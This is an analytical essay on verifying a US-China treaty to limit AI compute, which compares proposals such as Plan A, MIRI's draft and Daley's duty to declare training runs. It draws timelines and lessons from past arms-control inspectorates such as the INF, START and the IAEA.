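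The team accepts the extra leakage because it fears bad regulation more than hidden projects. If research stays secret, officials who must decide whether a new technique is safe can consult only the companies that want to use it. Public records would let academics and rival firms find flaws in the technique. Publishing the records would also make cheating riskier, because a company that misused its research chips could not predict who would analyse the logs, or how.

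Openness should also weaken the motive to race. The team gives the example of models that reason in a form people cannot read. Many researchers would regret that change, but each company has reason to work on such designs in case a competitor does. If every competitor could copy the result at once, the work would bring little commercial advantage. A critic replied that being first, even briefly, is still worth something. One member of the team has since conceded on a podcast that openness alone is not enough and that slowing algorithmic progress must fall mainly to regulators.

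### Why the authors would rather add chips than ideas

AI systems improve when developers use more chips or find better algorithms. Plan A steers progress towards using more chips, because governments can destroy chips if the deal fails, but nobody can recall an algorithm once it has spread. A hidden project could copy a published algorithm overnight, but it would still have only the chips it had hidden. The AI Futures Project therefore welcomes the prospect of companies investing less in algorithms they cannot keep to themselves. It accepts that some algorithmic progress will continue, partly as a by-product of safety research.

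Critics doubt that governments could steer research in this way. One critic imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper on a new training method. Users begin to suspect that its model has become smarter. By the time an American agency with 200 staff has raised the matter with Indian regulators, several other companies have copied the method, and the president has other disputes to settle. The critic concluded that such regulation could at best halve the speed of progress. He would dismantle the chip factories and their equipment so that a race could not restart for 10 to 20 years.

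The AI Futures Project called this plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but noted one difficulty. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little geopolitical advantage in a world full of monitored chips, but might gain a lot in a world that had given them up. MIRI argues that hidden chips are equally dangerous however many others exist. The two claims address different worries, because the ratio of hidden to monitored chips affects whether a cheat could dominate its rivals, while the absolute number affects whether it could build a dangerous model at all. Plan A's growing stock of chips should be little comfort to someone who mainly fears the second. It also makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous, because each side would re-enter the race with more chips than before.

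### Chips diverted before the count

The regime is most vulnerable to cheating at the start, because once inspectors watch the factories and existing chips are in audited sites, a hidden project can use only the chips it diverted earlier. A government that expects a deal therefore has most reason to hide chips during negotiations, before anyone has the right to count them. The team relies on the size and power use of large data centres, and on the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, to find these chips.

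In one branch of the story, the AI Futures Project assumes that a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 per cent of the 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. A reader quotes a more hopeful figure from the plan, "99.99% confidence that 99.9% of the compute was verified", which would leave at most 200,000 of the same total unverified. The two figures may refer to different dates. Neither figure is settled. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team reports that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

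Either figure requires a very accurate count. To rule out a project of 500,000 by comparing production with declarations, the two sides would have to know the world total to within 0.25 per cent. An error of 1 per cent would be two million H100-equivalents, enough for four such projects. In practice the parties would have to find a hidden project by its buildings, power supply or staff. If it used actual H100s, the chips alone would draw about 350 megawatts at full load. That much power use is hard to hide at a single site, but easier if the chips are spread across 20.

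By the standards of MIRI's draft, such a stock would be a disaster, because at 40 per cent of peak speed it could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 14 hours. The AI Futures Project can tolerate it because the monitored research centres have about 200 times as much computing power. One reader calculated from the scenario that the covert project would reach superintelligence only around 2044, and asked why it needed more than ten years for work that an open race would have finished in about one. The AI Futures Project answered that computing power is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it. Another reader suggested that most chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a project unable to replace them would fall further behind.

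The team also thinks that the other side would very probably discover a project of this size, though it is less sure of that. It expects AI to help develop reliable lie detectors and privacy-preserving checks on AI use, which would make it very confident by 2040 that no such project exists. In the same discussion, an author put the chance of such lie detectors at about two thirds if AI stops at the level of the best human experts, and said that the case for Plan A does not depend on them. Even if that is right, some of the team's confidence about hidden projects does depend on them.

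The plan depends more on the assumption that advanced AI will keep needing enormous numbers of chips. The team estimates that about two thirds of new algorithms would reach a covert project, so a discovery that greatly reduced the need for chips would help that project more than anyone else. Alexander acknowledges that if academic hardware is one day enough to train a dangerous model, no deal that works without trust will be possible, and gives this as another reason not to let the regime run for many decades. One reader proposed using the number of chips needed as the plan's main warning signal. That seems right, and the parties could start measuring this number before they sign.

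### A lost lead, privacy and disputes

Americans who think their country is winning can object that the deal would erase its lead. One reader argued that if the deal capped AI at today's level, Chinese companies would catch up to the cap, and openness would stop anyone from pulling ahead again. If the deal then collapsed, dozens of laboratories around the world might be able to build superintelligence, rather than the one or two that could before. The authors' reply dealt with covert projects and left this point largely unanswered. They do want rivals to catch up, because they fear that a single company or country could use superintelligence to dominate everyone else. A reader who trusts the current leaders more than their rivals would still find it a bad deal.

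How much surveillance the *AI 2040 transparency plan* involves depends on what people use AI for. Companies don't have to keep records of ordinary uses such as chatbots, medicine or law, as long as the model is behind the frontier. When people use AI to design robots or chips, or for research that could help cause a pandemic, the data centre must log the AI's work. Guards then carry the logs to the research campuses, where safety researchers study them. AI systems that do AI research run only inside the campuses, under the tightest controls. Most people would keep about as much privacy as they have now, but they would have to use slightly older models.

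In the same discussion, one reader wanted stricter control, with criminal penalties for researchers who share advances in AI, because a sufficiently efficient algorithm could make limits on data centres useless. The AI Futures Project replied that, besides the usual objections to restricting speech, such a ban would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. It said it would consider going further if there were the political will and a way to limit the harm.

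Even with full access to each other's research, the two governments could disagree about what the rules forbid. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with a model that might learn on the job from small amounts of data. Such a model would have huge economic value, and a frantic argument follows over what to do. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic objects that the plan contains no procedure for settling such conflicts short of destroying the other side's chips. The lack of a procedure would matter even more in 2029 and 2030, when inventories are incomplete and an innocent mistake looks much like concealment. Negotiators could add a tribunal or a joint commission without changing the rest of the plan, but they would first have to find someone both governments trusted to cast the deciding vote.

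## The case for testing the checks before accepting limits

MIRI's draft and Plan A both impose limits while inspectors are still learning their jobs. Under a more gradual approach, states would first notify each other of large projects, exchange some data and test monitoring equipment together. They would negotiate limits once they knew what the equipment could detect.

The case for testing the checks first is that a government that complies with a limit, but cannot see whether its rival does, has reason to keep some chips in reserve. If the rival's intelligence service notices the reserve, the rival will take it as proof of cheating and build its own. Even Scher and colleagues, who want limits at once, write that without mutual confidence their framework could collapse under suspicion of covert projects.

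An untested check can also produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that inspectors monitor 100 sites, one of which hosts a forbidden project. Each month, their method has a 90 per cent chance of detecting that project and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each innocent site. It would raise about six alarms a month, of which five would be false. Such alarms would be a poor basis for sanctions, let alone sabotage. These numbers are invented, but without trials the parties to a real treaty would also be guessing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent, they would need about 300 monthly checks of innocent sites without a single false alarm, which would take a year with 25 test sites.

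Both governments could test the checks before either gave up any chips. If a trial failed, they would lose some money and could try another method, whereas a failed treaty might restart the race with more bitterness.

### Why a warning is easier to agree on than a cap

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) provides the most careful basis for the gradual view. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, asks what the United States and China could agree on while they continue to compete. In his reference case, each country must declare in advance any training run above a certain number of FLOP on covered chips. The agreement forbids only undeclared runs, so developers may still train above the threshold if they declare the run and accept monitoring.

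National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A jointly controlled secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If it found a discrepancy, it would ask for access to the site. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences are.

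Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap, because neither side has to slow down. That also makes it easier to accept. Under a cap, an honest party stops advancing while a cheating rival moves ahead, and it may discover the cheating too late to catch up. A party that only has a duty to declare can keep developing, so it loses only advance notice if a rival cheats. Governments can therefore tolerate more doubt about each other in the first years, when doubt will be high.

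The bargain still needs favourable conditions. Daley thinks it most plausible if both countries expect development to continue and neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. The burden of an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise must also outweigh the benefit of secrecy. He assumes these conditions without claiming that they hold, and warns that verification cannot create an interest in restraint where none exists. His threshold would become less useful over time, since developers can give models new abilities by using more computing power for inference, without a new training run.

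A warning is far too little for anyone who shares MIRI's fear of superintelligence. If the next declared run might produce a system that nobody can control, other states need a way to stop the run. A declaration would at least give them some time to object before the run ended, which they do not have today.

### What monitors learn besides compliance

Daley mainly argues that the problems of verifying AI make each other worse. He starts from the tradeoff between transparency and security that the UN scientists also describe. If a host restricts access to protect its secrets, more doubt remains about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the host's fear of spying.

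The first half of this argument comes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. Access is easiest to grant when the forbidden object stands apart from everything else, like a missile in its silo, and hardest when forbidden and permitted work happen in the same place. A large AI cluster is about as easy to see as a silo, but its owner may use it for commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes in the same week.

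If a treaty requires developers to declare runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, a campus of 20,000 H100s working at 40 per cent of peak speed could finish such a run in about two weeks. A host that reports only the total computation for each year reveals little beyond the size of the campus. But the report is nearly useless for verification, because an undeclared run of that size would use only 4 per cent of the year's capacity and be hidden among ordinary work.

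If the host reported daily totals instead, two weeks at full load would stand out, but so would every breakdown and the timing of the company's experiments. A rival could estimate how reliable the chips are and how quickly the host could mobilise them in a crisis. The heavy load might still come from a popular new product, so the monitors would ask for records of the traffic between chips. These would help them distinguish one large run from many small jobs, but might also reveal how the company organises its training, which is one of its most valuable secrets.

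As a compromise, the host might release the daily totals 90 days late, which would conceal its current plans. But the monitors would not see the first day of a two-week run until about 75 days after the run ended. Daley says that a regime which detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". A sceptic in Congress could fairly make the same complaint and demand live data. The two governments would then be further from agreement than when they started, even though neither had acted in bad faith.

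Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder to reach. With more capable AI, analysts could extract more evidence of cheating from the same reports, but also more secrets. The host would have to consider what a rival might infer years later from data the rival had stored.

Others are more hopeful about cryptography. In Lawfare, Ben Harack argued in April 2026 that a state could run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to a rival without revealing the data. Dong also argues, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, that modern cryptography can prove that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. If such methods worked across entire data centres, they would greatly ease the problem on the 20,000-chip campus, but they could not show that the host had no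 chips elsewhere.

Testing the checks could not settle how much remaining risk is acceptable. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, regards that as a political question, as it was when Washington and Moscow negotiated a nuclear test ban in 1963. Opponents of an agreement can treat every conceivable way to cheat as proof that nobody can verify it. Some of their objections will expose real defects, and others will be engineering requirements meant to kill the agreement. Legislators cannot easily tell the two apart without test results.

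### Trials that both sides could trust

Daley therefore wants joint testing to begin before governments commit to treaty positions. Engineers would measure what a system detects, how quickly it detects it, and what information it leaks, including when a rival makes repeated queries and combines the answers with other intelligence. Specialists would try to defeat the system using attack methods both sides had agreed to test. For the most sensitive trials, a panel trusted by both governments would publish its conclusions and margins of error but keep the methods secret. If the testers found cheating difficult, opponents who claimed it was easy would have to explain that result. Daley expects this to slow the cycle of suspicion but not to end it.

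Daley's precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It shows that technical work can come before political agreement. Daley admits that AI cannot wait that long, and that the group had existing arms-control institutions to rely on. He instead proposes short cycles of testing, which might start as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

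Some unofficial work is under way. On 24 November 2026, three days before the next round of official talks was due, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by 12 Chinese and Western authors. The paper draws lessons from past cooperation about the possibilities and limits of checking AI together, then examines how to turn broad goals into claims that somebody can check. For example, "no training run at this site exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP in March" is specific enough to verify, unlike a promise to develop AI responsibly.

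Shih and colleagues divide verification into three approaches that they consider complementary, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Audits and inspections would belong to oversight, cryptographic methods to proof, and monitoring equipment in data centres to infrastructure. In the campus example, inspectors could look for the hidden chips that a cryptographic proof would miss. Shih and colleagues also acknowledge that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, involving public authorities and companies. This conclusion is modest, but notable because Chinese and Western scholars reached it together.

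Shih and colleagues emphasise that both sides must be able to trust the research itself. Officials in Beijing could not rule out that a meter designed in California contained a hidden transmitter, and officials in Washington would have the same worry about a Chinese one. If engineers from both countries designed the meter and tried to break it, neither government would have to rely on the other's assurances.

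Such collaboration could leak secrets, but the risk looks smaller here than in most of the field. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues found verification research especially well suited to joint work between rivals (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann contributed to both papers, so the two are not fully independent. There is also some interest on the Chinese side. In September 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote for the university's centre for international security (CISS) that the two countries were beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety, and she urged both governments to move quickly.

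### Notices that companies do not yet have to supply

Official steps have been smaller. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies the dialogue and incident channel agreed in September as confidence-building measures. They are voluntary, have no provisions for verification or enforcement, and would not restrain either country's AI development. This is an acceptable place to start in the gradual view, because officials who exchange notices about accidents learn whom to call and what the other side means by its terms. They can also compare each notice with their own intelligence.

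*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes introducing such a channel in phases, modelled on the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. Technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and company representatives would sit in its working groups, and the two sides would review each incident afterwards. People with that experience could later help run a treaty secretariat.

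At present, the United States and China would have little to exchange. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (in Spanish), point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. The Chinese government has broad authority over its technology companies, but it divides oversight among several ministries and has no specialised central body for AI safety. Each country would have to fix these problems at home before its notices were of much use, and could do so without the other's permission.

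### American preparations that need no treaty

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, drew up a programme of this kind in August 2026 in response to a letter from more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. The letter asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research. The institute is unsure whether slowing that research would be wise, but it argues that the government should prepare anyway because a hurried response to a crisis would probably be worse. Most of its 23 recommendations would make sense even to someone who doubts that a treaty will ever exist.

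Several proposals concern verification. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would lead a consortium with industry to build and deploy prototypes. The consortium would set up hardware testbeds for government, companies and non-profit groups, run prize competitions with philanthropic money, and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would start their own programmes.

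The data centre is the most useful item on this list. A device that works on one server in a laboratory may fail among thousands, where technicians replace parts every day and the monitoring must not slow customers' work. In a working data centre, engineers could measure false alarms and leaks, and invite specialists to try to hide a training run. They would also learn how much monitoring costs. Companies will ask about this before they agree to host it.

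The institute also wants intelligence agencies to improve their own monitoring of foreign computing power. This doesn't require a rival's consent, and the results would help to check a later declaration. But it would not satisfy a rival that wanted proof about American chips, and an American testbed wouldn't either unless Chinese engineers could examine the equipment. The institute partly addresses this by recommending that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

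*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes the purpose of this research as enabling agreements "between mutually distrustful parties". Funding is an obvious obstacle. The institute proposes giving CAISI at least $84 million a year. CAISI's annual budget is $15 million, according to Lee and Hedlin, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute.

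Another part of the programme works against cooperation. The institute would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. Stricter controls may provide that leverage, but they would also give the Chinese government more to hide, because declaring all its chips would show the United States which ones had got past the controls.

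### MIRI's six stages

The gradual path that Scher and colleagues sketch in an appendix has six stages. They call it "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Both countries begin to track chips, make limited declarations and study methods of verification.
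2. They open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before large training runs and major releases. Once a year, each confidentially discloses the purpose and capabilities of its most consequential AI systems, the hardware that runs them, and the locations and capacities of its data centres. Weights and algorithms remain secret.
3. They negotiate the limits, and establish and test ways to verify how chips are used.
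4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time it provides to work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for its social and economic effects.
6. The world puts the solutions into practice and develops superintelligence under continued oversight.

The first three stages contain nearly everything that supporters of testing ask for, in almost the same order. The training notices in the second stage resemble Daley's reference case, although he would make them compulsory. Scher and colleagues differ from supporters of testing mainly in what they would do if a crisis suddenly made limits politically possible. They would impose limits at once, even if the two countries had completed only the first stage, while supporters of testing would still want results from the third stage first.

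The appendix gives no dates for the stages and no conditions for moving from one to the next. Two governments could therefore stay in the second stage indefinitely, exchanging annual disclosures while both trained ever larger models.

### Why the leading country might refuse

Some people doubt that the United States should accept monitoring at all. Daley himself explains why the country leading in AI might refuse. If a large enough lead brings a lasting and decisive advantage, advance warning weakens it. The leading country would therefore have no incentive to provide the warning that a country behind it would welcome.

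The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, objects to the whole approach, calling it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the real contest is over industrial inputs such as computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. In its view, China gains by slowing everyone else down while trying to speed up itself. This is a serious argument against a cap that only one side obeys, but a weaker one against a duty to declare training runs, which slows nobody. Inspectors could also count computing power, one of the inputs the institute lists.

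The American AI company Anthropic takes a position in between. It wants tighter export controls to protect the American lead in computing power, and argues that engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed while the United States is ahead. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Its advice is hard to time, because the United States has less need of an agreement as its lead grows but loses leverage if the lead shrinks.

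*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President Vance expressing a different doubt. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Better verification could address at least part of that concern. It would do little to persuade a leader who believes the race is winnable and worth winning, but such a leader would have to be very sure of both. A less certain government might accept some exposure of its own data centres in return for seeing into its rival's.

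### What years of testing would cost

Testing the checks before accepting limits gives everyone time to acquire more chips and better algorithms. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* judged in 2025 that states could, with a serious effort, verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years. If the trials take three years and algorithms improve at the rate MIRI assumes, a model that needs 10,000 H100s for a month at the start would need only about 370 by the end. Testers would have learned to detect clusters much larger than a violator would need by then.

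Long trials also give governments more time to hide chips. They would teach both sides how to cheat, since specialists from each country would learn which attacks had worked. A government that benefits from delay can keep finding reasons for more tests.

The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argued before the September summit that efforts to control AI lack time more than chips, energy or capital. Running trials alone does not slow AI development, so it uses up the time that safety researchers say they need. Governments could avoid some of this delay by starting to count chips while engineers test ways to check what the chips are being used for.

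Not everyone agrees that limits must wait for more testing. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. A successful trial could also give false confidence, because it would test equipment at a site whose owner had agreed to take part. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may obstruct verification before technical constraints do. To learn about those disputes, a trial would have to include a real inspection of a site that its host would rather keep closed, and few governments would allow that unless obliged to.

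Voluntary steps may also never lead to binding ones. The test-ban treaty that the Group of Scientific Experts helped to prepare opened for signature in 1996. Its sensors have detected every nuclear test that North Korea has announced. But 30 years later the treaty is not in force, because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

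## How long past treaties took to get inspections working

The test ban's sensors were running long before the treaty had any prospect of taking effect. A compute treaty's limits could instead become binding before inspectors are ready. MIRI's draft allows days for inspections to start, Plan A allows about a year for monitoring equipment, and supporters of testing expect the work to take several years. Earlier inspectorates recorded when they started, so these assumptions can be checked against experience.

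| Treaty or body | Signed | In force | First declaration | First inspection | Routine operation | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Dec 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 1 June 1988 | 1 July 1988 | All sites visited by 29 Aug 1988 | US agency: 40 in Feb 1988, 241 by end of 1990 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | Nov 1990 | 17 July 1992 (provisional) | Nov 1990 | 19 July 1992 | From Nov 1992 | US agency: 517 at end of 1991 |
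| START I | July 1991 | 5 Dec 1994 | Before entry into force; updated Jan 1995 | March 1995 | From mid-1995 | US agency: over 840 at end of 1996 |
| New START | April 2010 | 5 Feb 2011 | Late March 2011 | April 2011 | Full quota used in 2011 | – |
| IAEA statute | Oct 1956 | July 1957 | Separate for each agreement | Early 1960s | Grew during the 1960s | – |
| IAEA comprehensive safeguards | July 1968 (Non-Proliferation Treaty) | March 1970 | From early 1972 | From 1972 | Late 1970s in large industrial states | – |
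| Chemical Weapons Convention | Jan 1993 | 29 April 1997 | Due 29 May 1997 | June 1997 | Weapons sites 1997, US industry 2000 | More than 100 inspectors at the start |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | Sept 1996 | Not in force | None due | None possible yet | Sensor data from 2000 | – |

Most of the delay came before the treaties took effect, while governments ratified or argued. After that, inspectors reached their first site within three months in every case except the two that involved the IAEA. The number of parties explains less of the difference in speed than one might expect, since the Chemical Weapons Convention had 87 parties on its first day and inspections began about five weeks later.

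### Seven months from signature to first inspection

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. When Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987, the United States had no agency that could carry out the inspections. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) describes how the United States built one. Harahan was the new agency's historian and finished the book in 1993, so its judgements may be generous, but its dates agree with other official records.

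A ten-person military task force began planning a week before the signing. One candidate to run the inspections was the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had 188 employees and a budget of $29 million. The task force preferred the Defense Department, which had 3.3 million people and could find the staff within 90 days. The US government would face a similar choice if it wanted to inspect data centres at short notice, because CAISI, the obvious agency to provide AI expertise, is small.

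Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency on 15 January 1988. Its first 40 or so staff reported to a vacant office on 8 February, and by mid-March it had chosen 200 inspectors. The agency could move this fast because the armed forces already employed people with the right skills. Some had commanded missile units, others had served as attachés in Moscow, and many of the enlisted staff were Russian linguists. The first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, had no time to develop a full training programme, so he picked experienced team leaders and relied on their judgement.

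From April, American teams rehearsed at all 31 American sites, with some playing the Soviet inspectors. Two of Lajoie's colonels had recommended a delay, partly because several team members were unavailable. He refused because the Senate might approve the treaty within weeks. One officer who took part thought afterwards that the mistakes had been useful, because it was better to make them before the treaty took effect.

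Negotiators had left many practical details out of the treaty. Delegations from the two countries met three times between March and May and settled more than a hundred of them, down to whether an inspector could carry a torch and a compass. Disagreements about what the treaty meant went to the foreign ministers. The Senate delayed its final debate until the two governments had clarified nine such points in writing.

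According to later chapters of the same history, the two sides exchanged updated inventories on 1 June, the day the treaty entered into force. The Soviet Union declared 5,439 missiles, launchers and other items at 130 sites, and the United States declared 2,332 at 31 sites. Each side also had to hand over the names of its inspectors within a day, according to *First American Inspections*, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online. An American team flew to Moscow on 1 July and inspected a missile base at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus.

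The United States had 20 teams of up to ten people to inspect 130 Soviet sites, or six or seven sites per team. Each team had 24 hours at a site to confirm the number of declared items. To move everyone in and out, the US Air Force flew 54 missions from Frankfurt to Moscow in 60 days and another 31 from Japan to Ulan-Ude in Siberia, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By the end of July, four of the treaty's five types of inspection were under way. The exception was short-notice visits, according to the federation. By 29 August, both sides had inspected every declared site.

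The early months were by far the busiest. The encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reports more than 230 inspections in the first year. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). That adds up to 185 per side. Counting inspections of every type, the United States carried out 851 in 13 years, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540.

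The inspection quotas could fall because both sides had destroyed all the missiles by May 1991. A compute treaty that left chips in use would not allow the same reduction. Its inspectors would face the same rush at the start, when they had the least experience, and would then have to keep up with new chips every year.

### The scanner that arrived late

The treaty also let each country station up to 30 inspectors outside one factory in the other country. The Americans went to Votkinsk, east of Moscow, where a plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had a similar-looking stage, so the inspectors had to tell forbidden products from permitted ones. That task is closer to telling training from inference than anything in the baseline inspections.

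The American inspectors at Votkinsk started with simple methods. On their first day at the plant in July 1988, they patrolled its 4.7-kilometre perimeter and began checking every vehicle that left. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes shifts of a duty officer and three inspectors, who worked from a temporary Soviet building and slept at a hotel in town. Permanent housing was ready the following April.

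The better method was CargoScan, an X-ray machine that could distinguish the two missiles inside a railcar. The two governments did not sign the memorandum on its procedures until 21 December 1989. Engineers installed the last equipment in January 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet officials then objected to the operating procedures, the storage of the magnetic tapes and the X-ray safety rules. On 9 March, they took three railcars carrying missiles out of the plant without a scan.

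Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, in what was thought to be the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Experts from both countries spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the machine was working by the end of March, 22 months after the treaty entered into force.

In the meantime, the inspectors measured railcars by hand, and when Soviet officials removed the first of the unscanned missiles, they opened its canister so that the Americans could look inside. According to The Moscow Times (2015), the scanner was the only part of the verification system that ran late. But opponents such as Senator Jesse Helms used the delay as evidence that nobody could verify peace.

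This is the INF episode that should most worry anyone who hopes to install monitoring equipment quickly. Bringing one X-ray machine into use at one gate took nearly two years, although the technology was established and both governments wanted the treaty to succeed. Devices that monitor power or network traffic would have to work in many data centres, which are full of commercial secrets. Plan A's timetable therefore depends heavily on the crash programme that its team wrote into the earlier years of the story. If that programme produced working devices but no agreed rules for using them, a dispute like the one over CargoScan could arise at every campus.

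Permanent monitoring also takes a lot of people. At the INF Treaty's limit of 30 resident inspectors per site, 100 data centres would need 3,000 inspectors from each country. Under the INF Treaty, each country kept 30 inspectors at a single gate until the arrangement ended on 31 May 2001, according to DTRA, the American agency that had taken over the work by then.

### Using the wait before entry into force

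START I, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, took much longer to start, for reasons that had little to do with inspection. George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed it in July 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. Four of the new states had strategic nuclear weapons on their soil. They joined the treaty through a protocol signed in May 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*, but the treaty did not enter into force until 5 December 1994.

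The parties used some of the delay to prepare. They exhibited the weapons between September 1991 and February 1992 (Willford, 1997, *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*). They also exchanged preliminary data, and the joint commission for settling disputes met before the treaty took effect. Brigadier General Gregory Govan, who then led the inspection agency, announced that baseline inspections would start on 1 March and last 120 days (Department of Defense, 1995, *DoD News Briefing*). He compared them to an audit that establishes the balance of a bank account, after which inspectors would make spot checks.

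American teams would visit 65 sites in the former Soviet Union, and inspectors would visit 36 sites in the United States. Govan first gave the American figure as 38, then corrected himself when a reporter pointed out that this included the two airports where inspectors would arrive. A week earlier, Carey (1995) had reported him as saying 71 and 38. The miscount did no harm because the treaty itself listed the sites. Under a compute treaty, a "site" could be a building, a campus or a few rented rooms, and the two governments would need to agree on a definition before anyone could tell whether a declaration was complete.

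New START replaced START I with lower limits, but came too late to avoid a gap in inspections. These had stopped when START I expired in December 2009, according to DVIDS's *New START Treaty to Take Effect Feb. 5*. The presidents signed the new treaty on 8 April 2010, and the Department of Defense dates the Senate's consent to 22 December and entry into force to 5 February 2011. The parties then had 45 days from entry into force to exchange databases and could begin inspections after 60 days, according to Defence IQ's *Arms Control and International Security*.

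Both sides kept to the schedule. Brookings reported that each handed over about 100 pages of data on its forces in late March. The first American team reached Russia in mid-April, according to the State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011). The department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) reports that each country had used all 18 of its permitted inspections by the end of the year. START I had allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, but many New START visits collected information that would previously have required two visits, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

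By 2011 the United States and Russia had been inspecting each other for more than 20 years, and they still allowed themselves 60 days before the first visit. That counts somewhat against MIRI's figure of day 1. However, neither government was in a hurry, and there is no evidence that they needed the full 60 days.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe suggests that inspections under a large multilateral treaty can start quickly. The treaty limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other equipment, and it eventually had 30 parties and six official languages. Its members agreed to apply it provisionally from 17 July 1992, before every state had finished ratifying it. American inspectors were at a Russian site two days later. They had carried out about 100 mock inspections over the previous year, and the US inspection agency had more than doubled its staff during 1991, largely for this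 treaty. In the first 120 days, the United States carried out 44 inspections, and American bases in Europe received 23.

### Why the IAEA took longer

The IAEA, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, gained the legal power to inspect when its statute entered into force in July 1957, but it had no rules for inspections. Inspectors could visit only where a state had accepted safeguards, usually in return for nuclear supplies. The agency's board did not adopt its first safeguards rules until 1961, and these covered only small reactors. Inspections followed in the early 1960s. The board extended the rules to large reactors in 1964 and to plants that process nuclear fuel later in the decade.

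Political resistance was a bigger obstacle to nuclear inspections than the difficulty of measuring uranium. The Soviet Union and India, among others, opposed strong safeguards in the early years, and no government had promised to open all its nuclear facilities. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in March 1970, changed that by requiring states without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The first parties had 180 days to start negotiating an agreement with the agency and another 18 months to bring it into force.

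A committee in Vienna spent the first year writing a model agreement. Finland, which had one small research reactor, brought the first agreement into force in February 1972, a few weeks before the deadline. Finland's first report on its nuclear material was due by the end of March. Countries with larger nuclear industries took longer. West Germany, Italy and several neighbours already had a joint inspectorate and did not want the IAEA to duplicate its work. They signed an agreement in 1973, but it took effect only in 1977, the same year as Japan's.

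Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds it encouraging that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. He advises states to start with an incomplete system for AI, with powers that let them close its gaps quickly once there is the political will. This fits Plan A's approach of improving the checks as the regime runs.

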